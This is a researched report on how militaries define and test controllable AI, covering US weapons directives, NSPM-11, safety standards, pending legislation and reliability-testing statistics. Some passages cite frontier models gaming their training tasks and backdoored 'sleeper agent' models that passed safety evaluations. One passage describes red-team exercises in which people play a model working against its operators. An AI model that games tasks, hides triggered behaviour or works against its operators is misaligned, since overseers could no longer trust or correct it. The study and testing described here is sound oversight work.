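# Military demand for controllable AI and the oversight methods it has produced

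## What do militaries mean by controllable AI, and why do they want it?

Militaries call an AI system controllable when the people responsible for it can monitor what it does and correct or stop it. Armed forces want this control over weapons and, increasingly, over the general-purpose AI models that help their staffs sift intelligence and plan operations. They require it in testing rules, contracts and the doctrine that operators learn. Civilian AI safety researchers want something similar for their own reasons, which raises the question of whether military demand has produced methods they can use.

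Oversight is everything people and tools do to observe, judge and correct an AI system, in training or in use. Test and evaluation is one part of oversight, in which testers gather data about a system under stated conditions and judge it against stated criteria. Alignment is a property of the system itself. An aligned system pursues the objectives its developers or users intend.

### Weapons and their operators

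Since the early 1980s, about forty militaries have fielded weapons that pick their own targets, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz is a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons. His standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles come in than a crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and shoots them down.

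The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sorts autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by what the operator does. Under its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", which means a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the phrases common in public debate: the human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

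The boundaries between these categories are less clear than their names suggest. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hard case in which a drone swarm sets out after a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

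A weapon's autonomy in use depends as much on what its operators allow it to do as on its design. The US company Anduril builds the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each strike, so, as Just Security observes, users operate a plausibly autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The operator's role can be changed without modifying the airframe.

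US policy does not require manual control of weapons in any of these categories. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that it does not require manual control.

### Controllability, steerability and alignment

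The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber tools, so it does not apply to a language model that ranks intelligence reports or drafts a plan of attack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, covers much more. It requires US defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each of those four terms.

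Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results, and can "take corrective action as needed". Steerability means that they can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they set. Reliability and robustness are more familiar from engineering. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance when conditions change, even in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

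The word "alignment" does not appear in the memorandum. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that researchers use the word in more than one sense. In the narrow sense, which the paper adopts, alignment means that a system pursues the objectives its makers or users intended. The broader sense also covers whether the system's effects on society are desirable. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment differently in its lexicon, as a measure of how far models represent human preferences or values.

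Steerability comes closest to the narrow sense of alignment, but it describes people's power over a system rather than the state the system is in. Engineers can steer a very steerable model badly, or give it an objective that turns out to mean something other than they thought. Controllability does not depend on the system's objectives, so a misaligned model is still controllable if its operators notice what it is doing and can halt it in time. CNAS recommends exercises based on this idea, in which a red team (people who play the adversary) acts as a model working against its own operators, and the agency checks whether its safeguards detect and contain the attempt.

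The memorandum's definition of controllability is loose. It does not specify how soon corrective action must come, who may take it, or how much an operator must be able to see. A supplier could probably call any model with an activity log and an off switch controllable. Precise requirements would have to come from testing standards, and the White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit a common set of testing methods.

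The memorandum also orders agencies to prioritise developing technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as far as Congress provides the money. This is a direct statement of military demand for control, though it specifies no sum or programme. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not a dramatic break with the Biden administration's policy and that it rightly emphasised testing, steerability and controllability.

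Other governments have asked for much the same thing. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted "governability" as one of its ethical principles for AI, which includes people being able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds the same principle in NATO's 2021 list and similar ones in British and Indian documents, and notes that China endorsed safety and control in more general terms at the United Nations in 2022. It also warns that this agreement is thin and hides likely differences in how each state will put the principles into practice.

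Analysts also disagree about which part of a military system needs to be controllable. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets. It interprets NSPM-11 as requiring that software to be controllable too, and argues that the weapons directive should do the same. If the Pentagon accepts that view, the rules for missiles and the problems of general-purpose AI will overlap far more than they do now.

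### Three things a commander may want

In ordinary speech, "control" covers several different things a commander may want. One is predictable behaviour, so that people who know the situation can tell in advance what the system will do. Another is the power to intervene, which NSPM-11 calls controllability. A third is obedience, meaning that the system carries out the order of whoever has authority, as that person meant it.

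An old-fashioned radar-homing missile has some of these properties but not others. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Its behaviour is highly predictable, but nobody can call it back. It obeys its instructions literally. Horowitz points out to Schneider that the missile will go to the radar even if it is on top of a school or a hospital.

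A large language model in a data centre has roughly the opposite profile. Its operators can usually shut it off within moments, but they have no good way to predict how it will act across varied situations, because its behaviour comes from up to trillions of learned numbers rather than rules an engineer can read. A method that secures one kind of control may therefore do little for a system that lacks another, which matters when AI developers consider borrowing from weapons engineering.

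### The incentive argument

A military can justify paying for control on self-interest alone. A weapon is useful to a commander only if it strikes its intended target. Horowitz tells Schneider that the survival of the people who use a weapon may depend on whether it works, and that an unreliable or unsafe weapon does not work.

A faulty weapon often endangers its own side first, as when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Defense One (2015) notes that the Patriot crews could at least walk up to the batteries and disable them. With no human in the loop, a malfunctioning or hacked weapon could keep engaging targets until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it. A software kill switch helps only while the communications link works and the weapon still responds to commands.

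Militaries also have reason to want control because of how an enemy might react to an AI system's actions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine an armed AI system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back, which could start a fight neither government wanted. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a stable relationship between rivals as one in which war begins only if somebody decides on it. He recalls the night in 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. No AI was involved, but a system that acted on its own warning would have given Petrov no chance to make that judgment.

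An uncontrolled weapon also damages the chain of command. Armed forces depend on authority passing down through named people who answer for what happens below them. If a machine attacks something nobody chose, the officers above it take the blame for a decision none of them made. The Pentagon's directive calls such an attack an "unintended engagement". The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom to use force) and the commander's intent allow.

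Each of these harms falls on the force that fielded the weapon, so that force should be willing to spend money and time, and give up some performance, to prevent them. This reasoning about motives seems sound, but it predicts less than it may appear to, for two reasons.

Militaries want AI to be controllable, but only as far as the mission allows. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as cutting unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and its glossary specifies that this does not mean never firing. The incentive is also weaker among senior leaders. Soldiers in the field have training and standard procedures, and their own lives are at stake. Horowitz doubts that the same discipline binds senior leaders who consult AI tools about whom to strike, and he worries about them more than about drone swarms.

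### Trust as the next limit

CNAS makes the fullest version of the incentive argument for general-purpose models. Its paper argues that AI has so far been of limited use to national security because it was not capable enough to analyse complex intelligence or plan an operation reliably. As models improve, the limit becomes how far agencies trust them. Agencies currently restrict what a system can reach: an analysis tool sees only some of the data, a planning tool cannot issue orders, and a cyber tool runs inside a sealed environment. A more capable system is worth more without those restrictions, but a sensible agency will remove them only if it is confident that the system is aligned.

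More of the usual testing would not by itself provide that confidence, because misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. Better capabilities make an unreliable targeting system more accurate, but if a system has learned to look for the wrong things, they make it better at finding those things. Misalignment can also stay hidden during development. In one experiment that CNAS cites, researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right. During training, seeking the coin and running to the right had produced identical behaviour. A misaligned system can also take many consistent steps in the wrong direction, whereas an unreliable one makes scattered mistakes that it may correct.

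War makes this worse because combat keeps producing situations that were not in the training data, partly through the enemy's deliberate efforts. Developers also tend to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work requires secrecy, deception of an enemy and the use of force, each only in authorised settings. Training a model to deceive only in those settings is harder than training it never to deceive.

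CNAS expects the companies that build the models to spend too little on alignment research, even though they have a commercial motive to do it, since customers cannot make full use of a model they do not trust. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, are competing for market share, and hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation depend on visible measures of whose model is best. They therefore find it hard to justify moving scarce researchers and computing power from that competition to problems that may arise later. There are also few solid signals of how much alignment research would be enough, and outsiders struggle to judge whether a given developer's effort is adequate.

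That last reason looks like the strongest, because it also applies to the Pentagon, which cannot reward developers for a quality it cannot measure. The evidence on the other reasons is mixed, and some of it comes from the paper itself. Two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, conspicuously gamed the tasks they were trained on, and later releases from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. So competition did lead to some fixes. It seems to do so when customers can see the fault, so developers are more likely to neglect misalignment that customers cannot see. CNAS wants federal research agencies to fund work on that kind of misalignment, as well as independent evaluators who do not rely on developers' claims.

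### Reasons to accept less control

Militaries also have some good reasons to give up control. The most obvious is that a person can intervene only through a link to the weapon, and an enemy will try to jam it. CSIS calls this link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, because most of them crash or drift off course without it. Some Ukrainian drones can therefore finish an attack on their own if they lose the signal in the last kilometre. Their builders gave up the chance to call off the strike because drones that depended on the signal would often have failed to strike at all.

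People are also slow and scarce. Phalanx has an automatic mode because a crew cannot aim at a dozen missiles in the seconds available. On the Ukrainian front, according to CSIS, it can take three to six people to get a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its camera) to its target, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. An army that closely supervises each drone will field fewer of them.

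Competition increases both pressures. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment". CSIS similarly argues that caution carries its own risks while Russia fields fully autonomous weapons and learns from every engagement. The factual premise is shaky, since CSIS also reports in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on an individual platform, and that Russia's V2U drone has only come closest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how such uncertainty feeds a race, because officials who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate their importance as a precaution and resist regulating their own side for fear of losing an advantage.

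A state may accept more risk when it feels less secure. Horowitz applies this idea to nuclear forces. A government has little reason to hand warning or launch decisions to fast, untested software if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first attack to strike back, but it has more reason if it fears losing its arsenal in the first hour. He offers this as theory because militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, which leaves almost no evidence to test it on.

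Budgets give a rough idea of American priorities. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that buys and integrates uncrewed systems, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts its fiscal year 2027 request at roughly $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on guidance to set up a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. Some of the group's money will surely go to testing and safeguards, but NSPM-11's order to fund research on control did not specify an amount.

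Jamming and speed are arguments against keeping a person able to intervene, but if anything they make predictability more valuable, because a weapon that nobody can recall needs to do what its users expect. One would therefore expect armed forces to have invested most heavily in ways to establish a machine's behaviour before launch, and in onboard safeguards that need no radio link. The emphasis differs in much civilian work on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), where a person or another program can often watch the work and interrupt it.

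### How to tell where a method came from

Even a strong military demand for control may not have produced much that others can use. Similarities between military and civilian ideas are poor evidence that it did. For example, one Pentagon principle is that people must be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, but a safety researcher who insists on an off switch may never have heard of that principle.

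A method that both defence engineers and AI developers use could have one of three histories. AI developers may have borrowed it from defence organisations, which first developed it for their own purposes. Both groups may have separately adapted a civilian method, such as a safety practice from aviation or the chemical industry. Or AI developers may have arrived at it independently. Military demand can be credited with the method's existence only if AI developers borrowed it. If both groups adapted a civilian method, the military may still deserve credit for refinements that AI developers then adopted.

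Dates alone cannot settle which history is true, because an earlier defence version may have had no influence. Better evidence is a citation, a contract, or an engineer who brought the method from one field to the other. Without such evidence, it is safer to assume independent invention, because people who face similar problems often reach similar answers.

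## What must be shown before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

In the United States, the rules start with Pentagon directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive requires developers to verify and test every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them.

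### Human judgment

The directive's first requirement is for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it never defines "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) repeats an example in which it would be enough for a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which then operates on its own.

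Even people inside the Defense Department misstate what its policy requires of human operators. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise the engagement. It did not, and it still doesn't. In June 2026 a Defense Department official, in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have meant only that somebody decides to switch the weapon on, which is equally true of a landmine. In the usual sense of the phrase, the claim is false, because the directive has a category for weapons that need no operator after activation.

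### What testing has to show

The directive requires verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the intended use. It also requires realistic testing in two stages. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the weapon. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it under conditions close to combat.

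This work, together with training and doctrine, must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also show that the weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. The Department of Defense's list of causes of failure includes coding errors, jamming, decoys, supply-chain tampering and faulty interaction between person and machine. A weapon can therefore fail even when its software runs as written, for example because its crew misreads the display.

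For weapons that contain AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before fielding, senior reviewers check that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. The policy thus assumes that testing will miss some faults. Developers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed.

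Testing continues after the first operational trials. Under the directive, engineers describe a weapon by its operating states and by a "state transition matrix" that records how it can pass from one state to another. A simple interceptor's states might be searching, tracking and firing. When a software update creates a new state, testers must establish how the weapon behaves in it. If an update changes the transitions, they may have to test the whole weapon again. They must also check that no update has degraded a critical safety feature. The Congressional Research Service interprets these rules as covering changes that come from machine learning.

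This rule is sensible for software whose modes engineers can list. It fits a large neural network poorly, because the network has no written list of states and retraining can shift its behaviour in many situations at once. A strict reading of the rule would require a full retest after every retraining, while a loose reading might require very little.

The directive also sets no pass mark. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and reviewers judge whether test plans are good enough given the harm an unintended engagement could do. That leaves open how many trials are enough, which is partly a statistical question.

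Two later documents are written for testers. DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a September 2025 guidebook deals with developmental testing of autonomous systems. The manual binds the programmes it covers, while the guidebook is only advisory, so engineers have more freedom in early developmental tests, when faults are cheapest to fix, than in later operational tests.

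### The operator's display and the end of an engagement

The directive requires the operator interface to show a trained operator which actions the system will perform and which are left to people, and to give clear feedback on the system's status. There must also be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data sources behind the weapon must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. This last requirement is easy to meet with a radar and a table of rules, but researchers cannot yet fully explain why a deep neural network classified a shape as a tank.

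If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits, the policy requires it to either end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. Only operator-supervised weapons must let a person intervene. Other autonomous weapons can comply by stopping themselves, for instance with a timer or a boundary on their map. This kind of safeguard works even when the enemy is jamming the radio. It resembles a crude form of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over from a complex controller.

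The limits cover only time, place and other conditions that somebody thought of in advance. A drone can attack the wrong vehicle without breaking any of them, as long as it stays within the permitted square kilometre and half hour. Preventing that depends on the testing and on whoever chose the area.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

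The two reviews differ mainly in the evidence they require. At the first, the officials examine the design and plans to see whether people will be able to exercise judgment, whether the weapon will stay within its limits, how it accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and how the developers intend to test it. A preliminary legal review must already be complete. By the second, the developers must have demonstrated that operators can use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war. Lawyers must have finished their review, and a system must be in place to monitor for changes in the environment, the data inputs or the way troops use the weapon.

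A modified weapon goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle;
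- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

All but the first of these exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning objects, not people. A Phalanx gun on a crewed warship is exempt, but it would need review if engineers reprogrammed it to pick out and fire at swimmers.

A drone that can operate with or without a human choosing its targets needs approval even if its users always choose them. This applies only if its makers intended it to have an autonomous mode, and the process relies on the military service that wants the weapon to submit it. A working group of officials from across the department advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. Programme staff must document any decision that a weapon is exempt.

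The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need" at the request of any of the reviewing officials. The waiver clause covers only the review and its checklists. It does not mention the directive's separate testing rules or the duty to follow the law of war, so on paper a weapon fielded urgently must still be tested, though the officials who would have read the results in the review may never see them.

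### How often officials have used the review

Very little about the senior reviews is public. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. After the 2023 revision, the department stopped saying whether any had. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of refusals to discuss any particular weapon. One senior official said that the department had "started that process" and was putting the new rigour into practice, but would not give details because they were classified.

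Outsiders cannot tell why the number was zero in 2019. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that fell outside the exemptions. The services may have designed and labelled their weapons to stay inside the exemptions, which would show that the policy was influencing designs without a meeting being held. Or they may have failed to submit weapons that fell outside them. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress has received an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators should know more.

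### How software autonomy raises the level of scrutiny

The directive leaves safety engineering to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety, issued in 2012. Engineers normally rate a hazard by how severe it would be and how likely it is. They can estimate the likelihood for a valve or a battery from past failures. New software has no such record, so the standard replaces likelihood with a measure of how much control the software has over the hazardous equipment.

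Engineers first grade the severity of each hazard. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the worst of four grades. They then place the software in one of five control categories, from fully autonomous at the top to no effect on safety at the bottom. A table combines severity and category into a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the "level of rigor", meaning the checks that developers must carry out.

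An air-defence battery, for example, might fire on a friendly aircraft. In one design, the software classifies the aircraft and launches in a second or two, and nothing can detect the error and stop the launch. In another, the software identifies the target and prepares the launch, but an operator must complete the command, and independent safeguards back up each step that could go wrong.

| Step | Software fires with no chance to intervene | Operator must complete the command |
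|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | 1, autonomous | 3, redundant fault tolerant |
| Criticality index | 1 | 2 |
| Required analysis | Requirements, architecture, design and code | Requirements, architecture and design |
| Required testing | In-depth, safety-specific | In-depth, safety-specific |
| Risk recorded if the work is incomplete | High | Serious |

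The operator's involvement removes only the safety analysis of the code itself. All the testing is still required, as is the analysis of requirements, architecture and design. A button alone is not enough to qualify for category 3, which also requires the independent safeguards.

A third design falls between these two. The software fires by itself but leaves enough time for an independent mechanism to stop it, which puts it in category 2. For a catastrophic hazard, category 2 gives the same index as category 1, so the chance to intervene does not reduce what is required of the developers. This seems right to me as engineering, or at least as caution, because a safeguard that has to notice an error and react in time is weaker than one that has to act before the weapon can fire.

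The standard is harder to apply to learned systems. For the most autonomous software, it adds a check of the code for safety faults, which makes sense when the code contains the decisions. In a neural network, the decisions lie in the learned weights, and the code that runs them may be only a few thousand lines of ordinary code, so the check loses most of its value. The principle of tying scrutiny to control still applies to AI agents, since a developer can ask what any agent could do before anyone could stop it.

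### Britain's version

Britain's nearest equivalent to Directive 3000.09 is Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, which covers AI across defence. It therefore applies to planning tools and maintenance programs, which the directive excludes, as well as to weapons. The publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, and wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

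"Oversight" and "control" suggest that a person stays involved while the system runs, whereas an American commander may exercise all the required judgment before launch. But the words "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" give British officials about as much room for interpretation as American officials have.

### How firm the American rules are

Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the working group, a flowchart and a set of ethical principles. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense, however, that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but still called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

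The directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for overseeing standards for realistic tests, approving test plans for major programmes and judging whether weapons have met the standard. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 people to about 45, saying that an internal review had found redundant work and functions that the law did not require. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

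The central office is useful because it does not belong to the service that wants the weapon, although the Pentagon has a point that it can duplicate the work of the services' own test agencies. The office's staff have shrunk just as the department is trying to field far more autonomous systems. Under a memo that Vincent obtained, the new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces.

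Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also favours speed. It ranks slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and includes the line "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues contrast it with an AI security provision in the 2026 defence act that requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. They expect the Pentagon to favour speed.

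The strategy did not repeal any test. It is more likely to affect how officials use their discretion, because much of the directive depends on words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "urgent". An official who believes delay is the greater danger can interpret those words loosely without breaking a rule.

### The order to revise the directive

NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". There is a reasonable case for this, since the 2023 text predates the use of large language models to help identify targets. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on the technology would be outdated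 within six months. The Pentagon also maintains that its forces comply with the law and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with software.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the haste in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after a single incident. An adversary who knew this would have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a shrewd argument to put to a defence secretary because it makes American power abroad depend on the safeguards. It remains a prediction, and Gallego cites no case in which an adversary has done this.

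Others worried that the memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who should conduct it or what it would involve (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Horowitz, whose office drafted the 2023 text, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and that the text was already meant to adapt to new technology. If he is right about the text, the need for an urgent rewrite is less obvious.

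The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no credible public report that the Pentagon had issued a revised directive, and the January 2023 version is the latest one open to the public. The department must inform the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that duty does not require a public announcement.

### What Congress has done

So far Congress has mostly demanded information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives the directive. This requirement does not let Congress block a waiver. Each notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year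 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must be unclassified, although the department may add a classified annex. The requirement also applies to "any successor directive", so rewriting the directive would not end it.

The same act deals separately with AI models that are not weapons. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to produce a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds, and that a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a very powerful model used by a small planning cell.

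The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 goes further. It would put the directive's review process into law and, for the first time, spell out some of what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as aviation does. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft also essentially bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons.

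These provisions could be considerably stricter than the directive, which requires a means of human intervention only for supervised weapons. A drone built to keep searching for targets after it loses its radio link might not meet them, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted "intervention". The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fully defining it.

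The committee's language largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) sorts systems into two levels by the danger they would pose if they failed to act as designed. The first level covers systems that would pose little or no risk to human life, and the second covers those that would pose moderate to high risk. The text applies these levels to supporting AI capabilities as well as to weapons, so targeting software would fall under rules that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it.

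The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a motion on 27 July to bring it before the full Senate. The House passed its own version after an earlier procedural vote on it failed. When Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, the Senate text was still the committee's version. The human-control provisions will bind the Pentagon only if the two chambers keep them in the final bill and the president signs it.

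## How much can testing prove about an AI system?

Pentagon policy requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended but does not specify how many trials that takes. Statisticians can calculate the number for a simple pass-or-fail test, but it is very large when failures must be very rare.

### Counting trials

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p each time troops use it. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. That number shrinks as n grows, so a long clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. The tester chooses a small number α, the acceptable risk that a weapon with failure rate p passes by luck, and runs enough trials to make

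(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the number of trials needed is

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. Testers call 1 − α the confidence level. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln α is about −2.996. To show that the weapon fails less than once in 100 uses, the tester divides −2.996 by ln 0.99, which is about −0.01005, and gets 298.1. So 299 trials must all succeed.

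| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3 divided by p. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many trials.

The result means that a weapon with a failure rate of p or worse would pass at most one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% chance that the weapon is good enough.

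If one of the 2,995 trials fails, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 630. Supporting the original claim of one in 1,000 takes 4,742 trials with no more than one failure, and the tester has to choose that plan at the start. Adding 1,747 trials only after seeing a failure gives the weapon a second chance to pass, and a weapon that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald, working for the US armed forces, developed sequential tests, which let testers decide after each trial whether to stop while still controlling the error rate. In this case, military demand produced a testing method that civilians now use widely.

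Weapons that meet the reliability requirement can also fail these tests. A weapon that fails on average once in 10,000 uses is ten times better than the one-in-1,000 requirement, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

Live trials of an expensive missile cannot come near these numbers. Fifty firings without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, and even that figure depends on conditions that are easy to violate.

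The trials have to be independent. If 3,000 clean runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 300 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, the tester has effectively run ten trials. Ten clean trials show only that the system fails in fewer than about 26% of scenarios.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If engineers repair a fault after trial 2,000, the first 2,000 trials tested a different system, and the count restarts at zero unless someone can show that the repair affected nothing else.

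Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. CNAS reports that Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. It says the models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour after further safety training. More trials would not have revealed that behaviour if none contained the trigger.

### Getting more from few trials

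Military testers cannot run three million live trials, so they try to learn more from each one. In a designed experiment, they vary several conditions at once according to a plan. With four conditions, such as weather, terrain, target type and jamming, and three settings for each, testing every combination would take 81 trials. A well-chosen set of nine still includes every pair of settings, such as fog with heavy jamming. Each setting appears in three of the nine trials, so testers can compare the fog trials with the clear-sky trials, which have the same mix of other settings. Ten conditions produce 59,049 combinations, but about fifteen trials still cover every pair.

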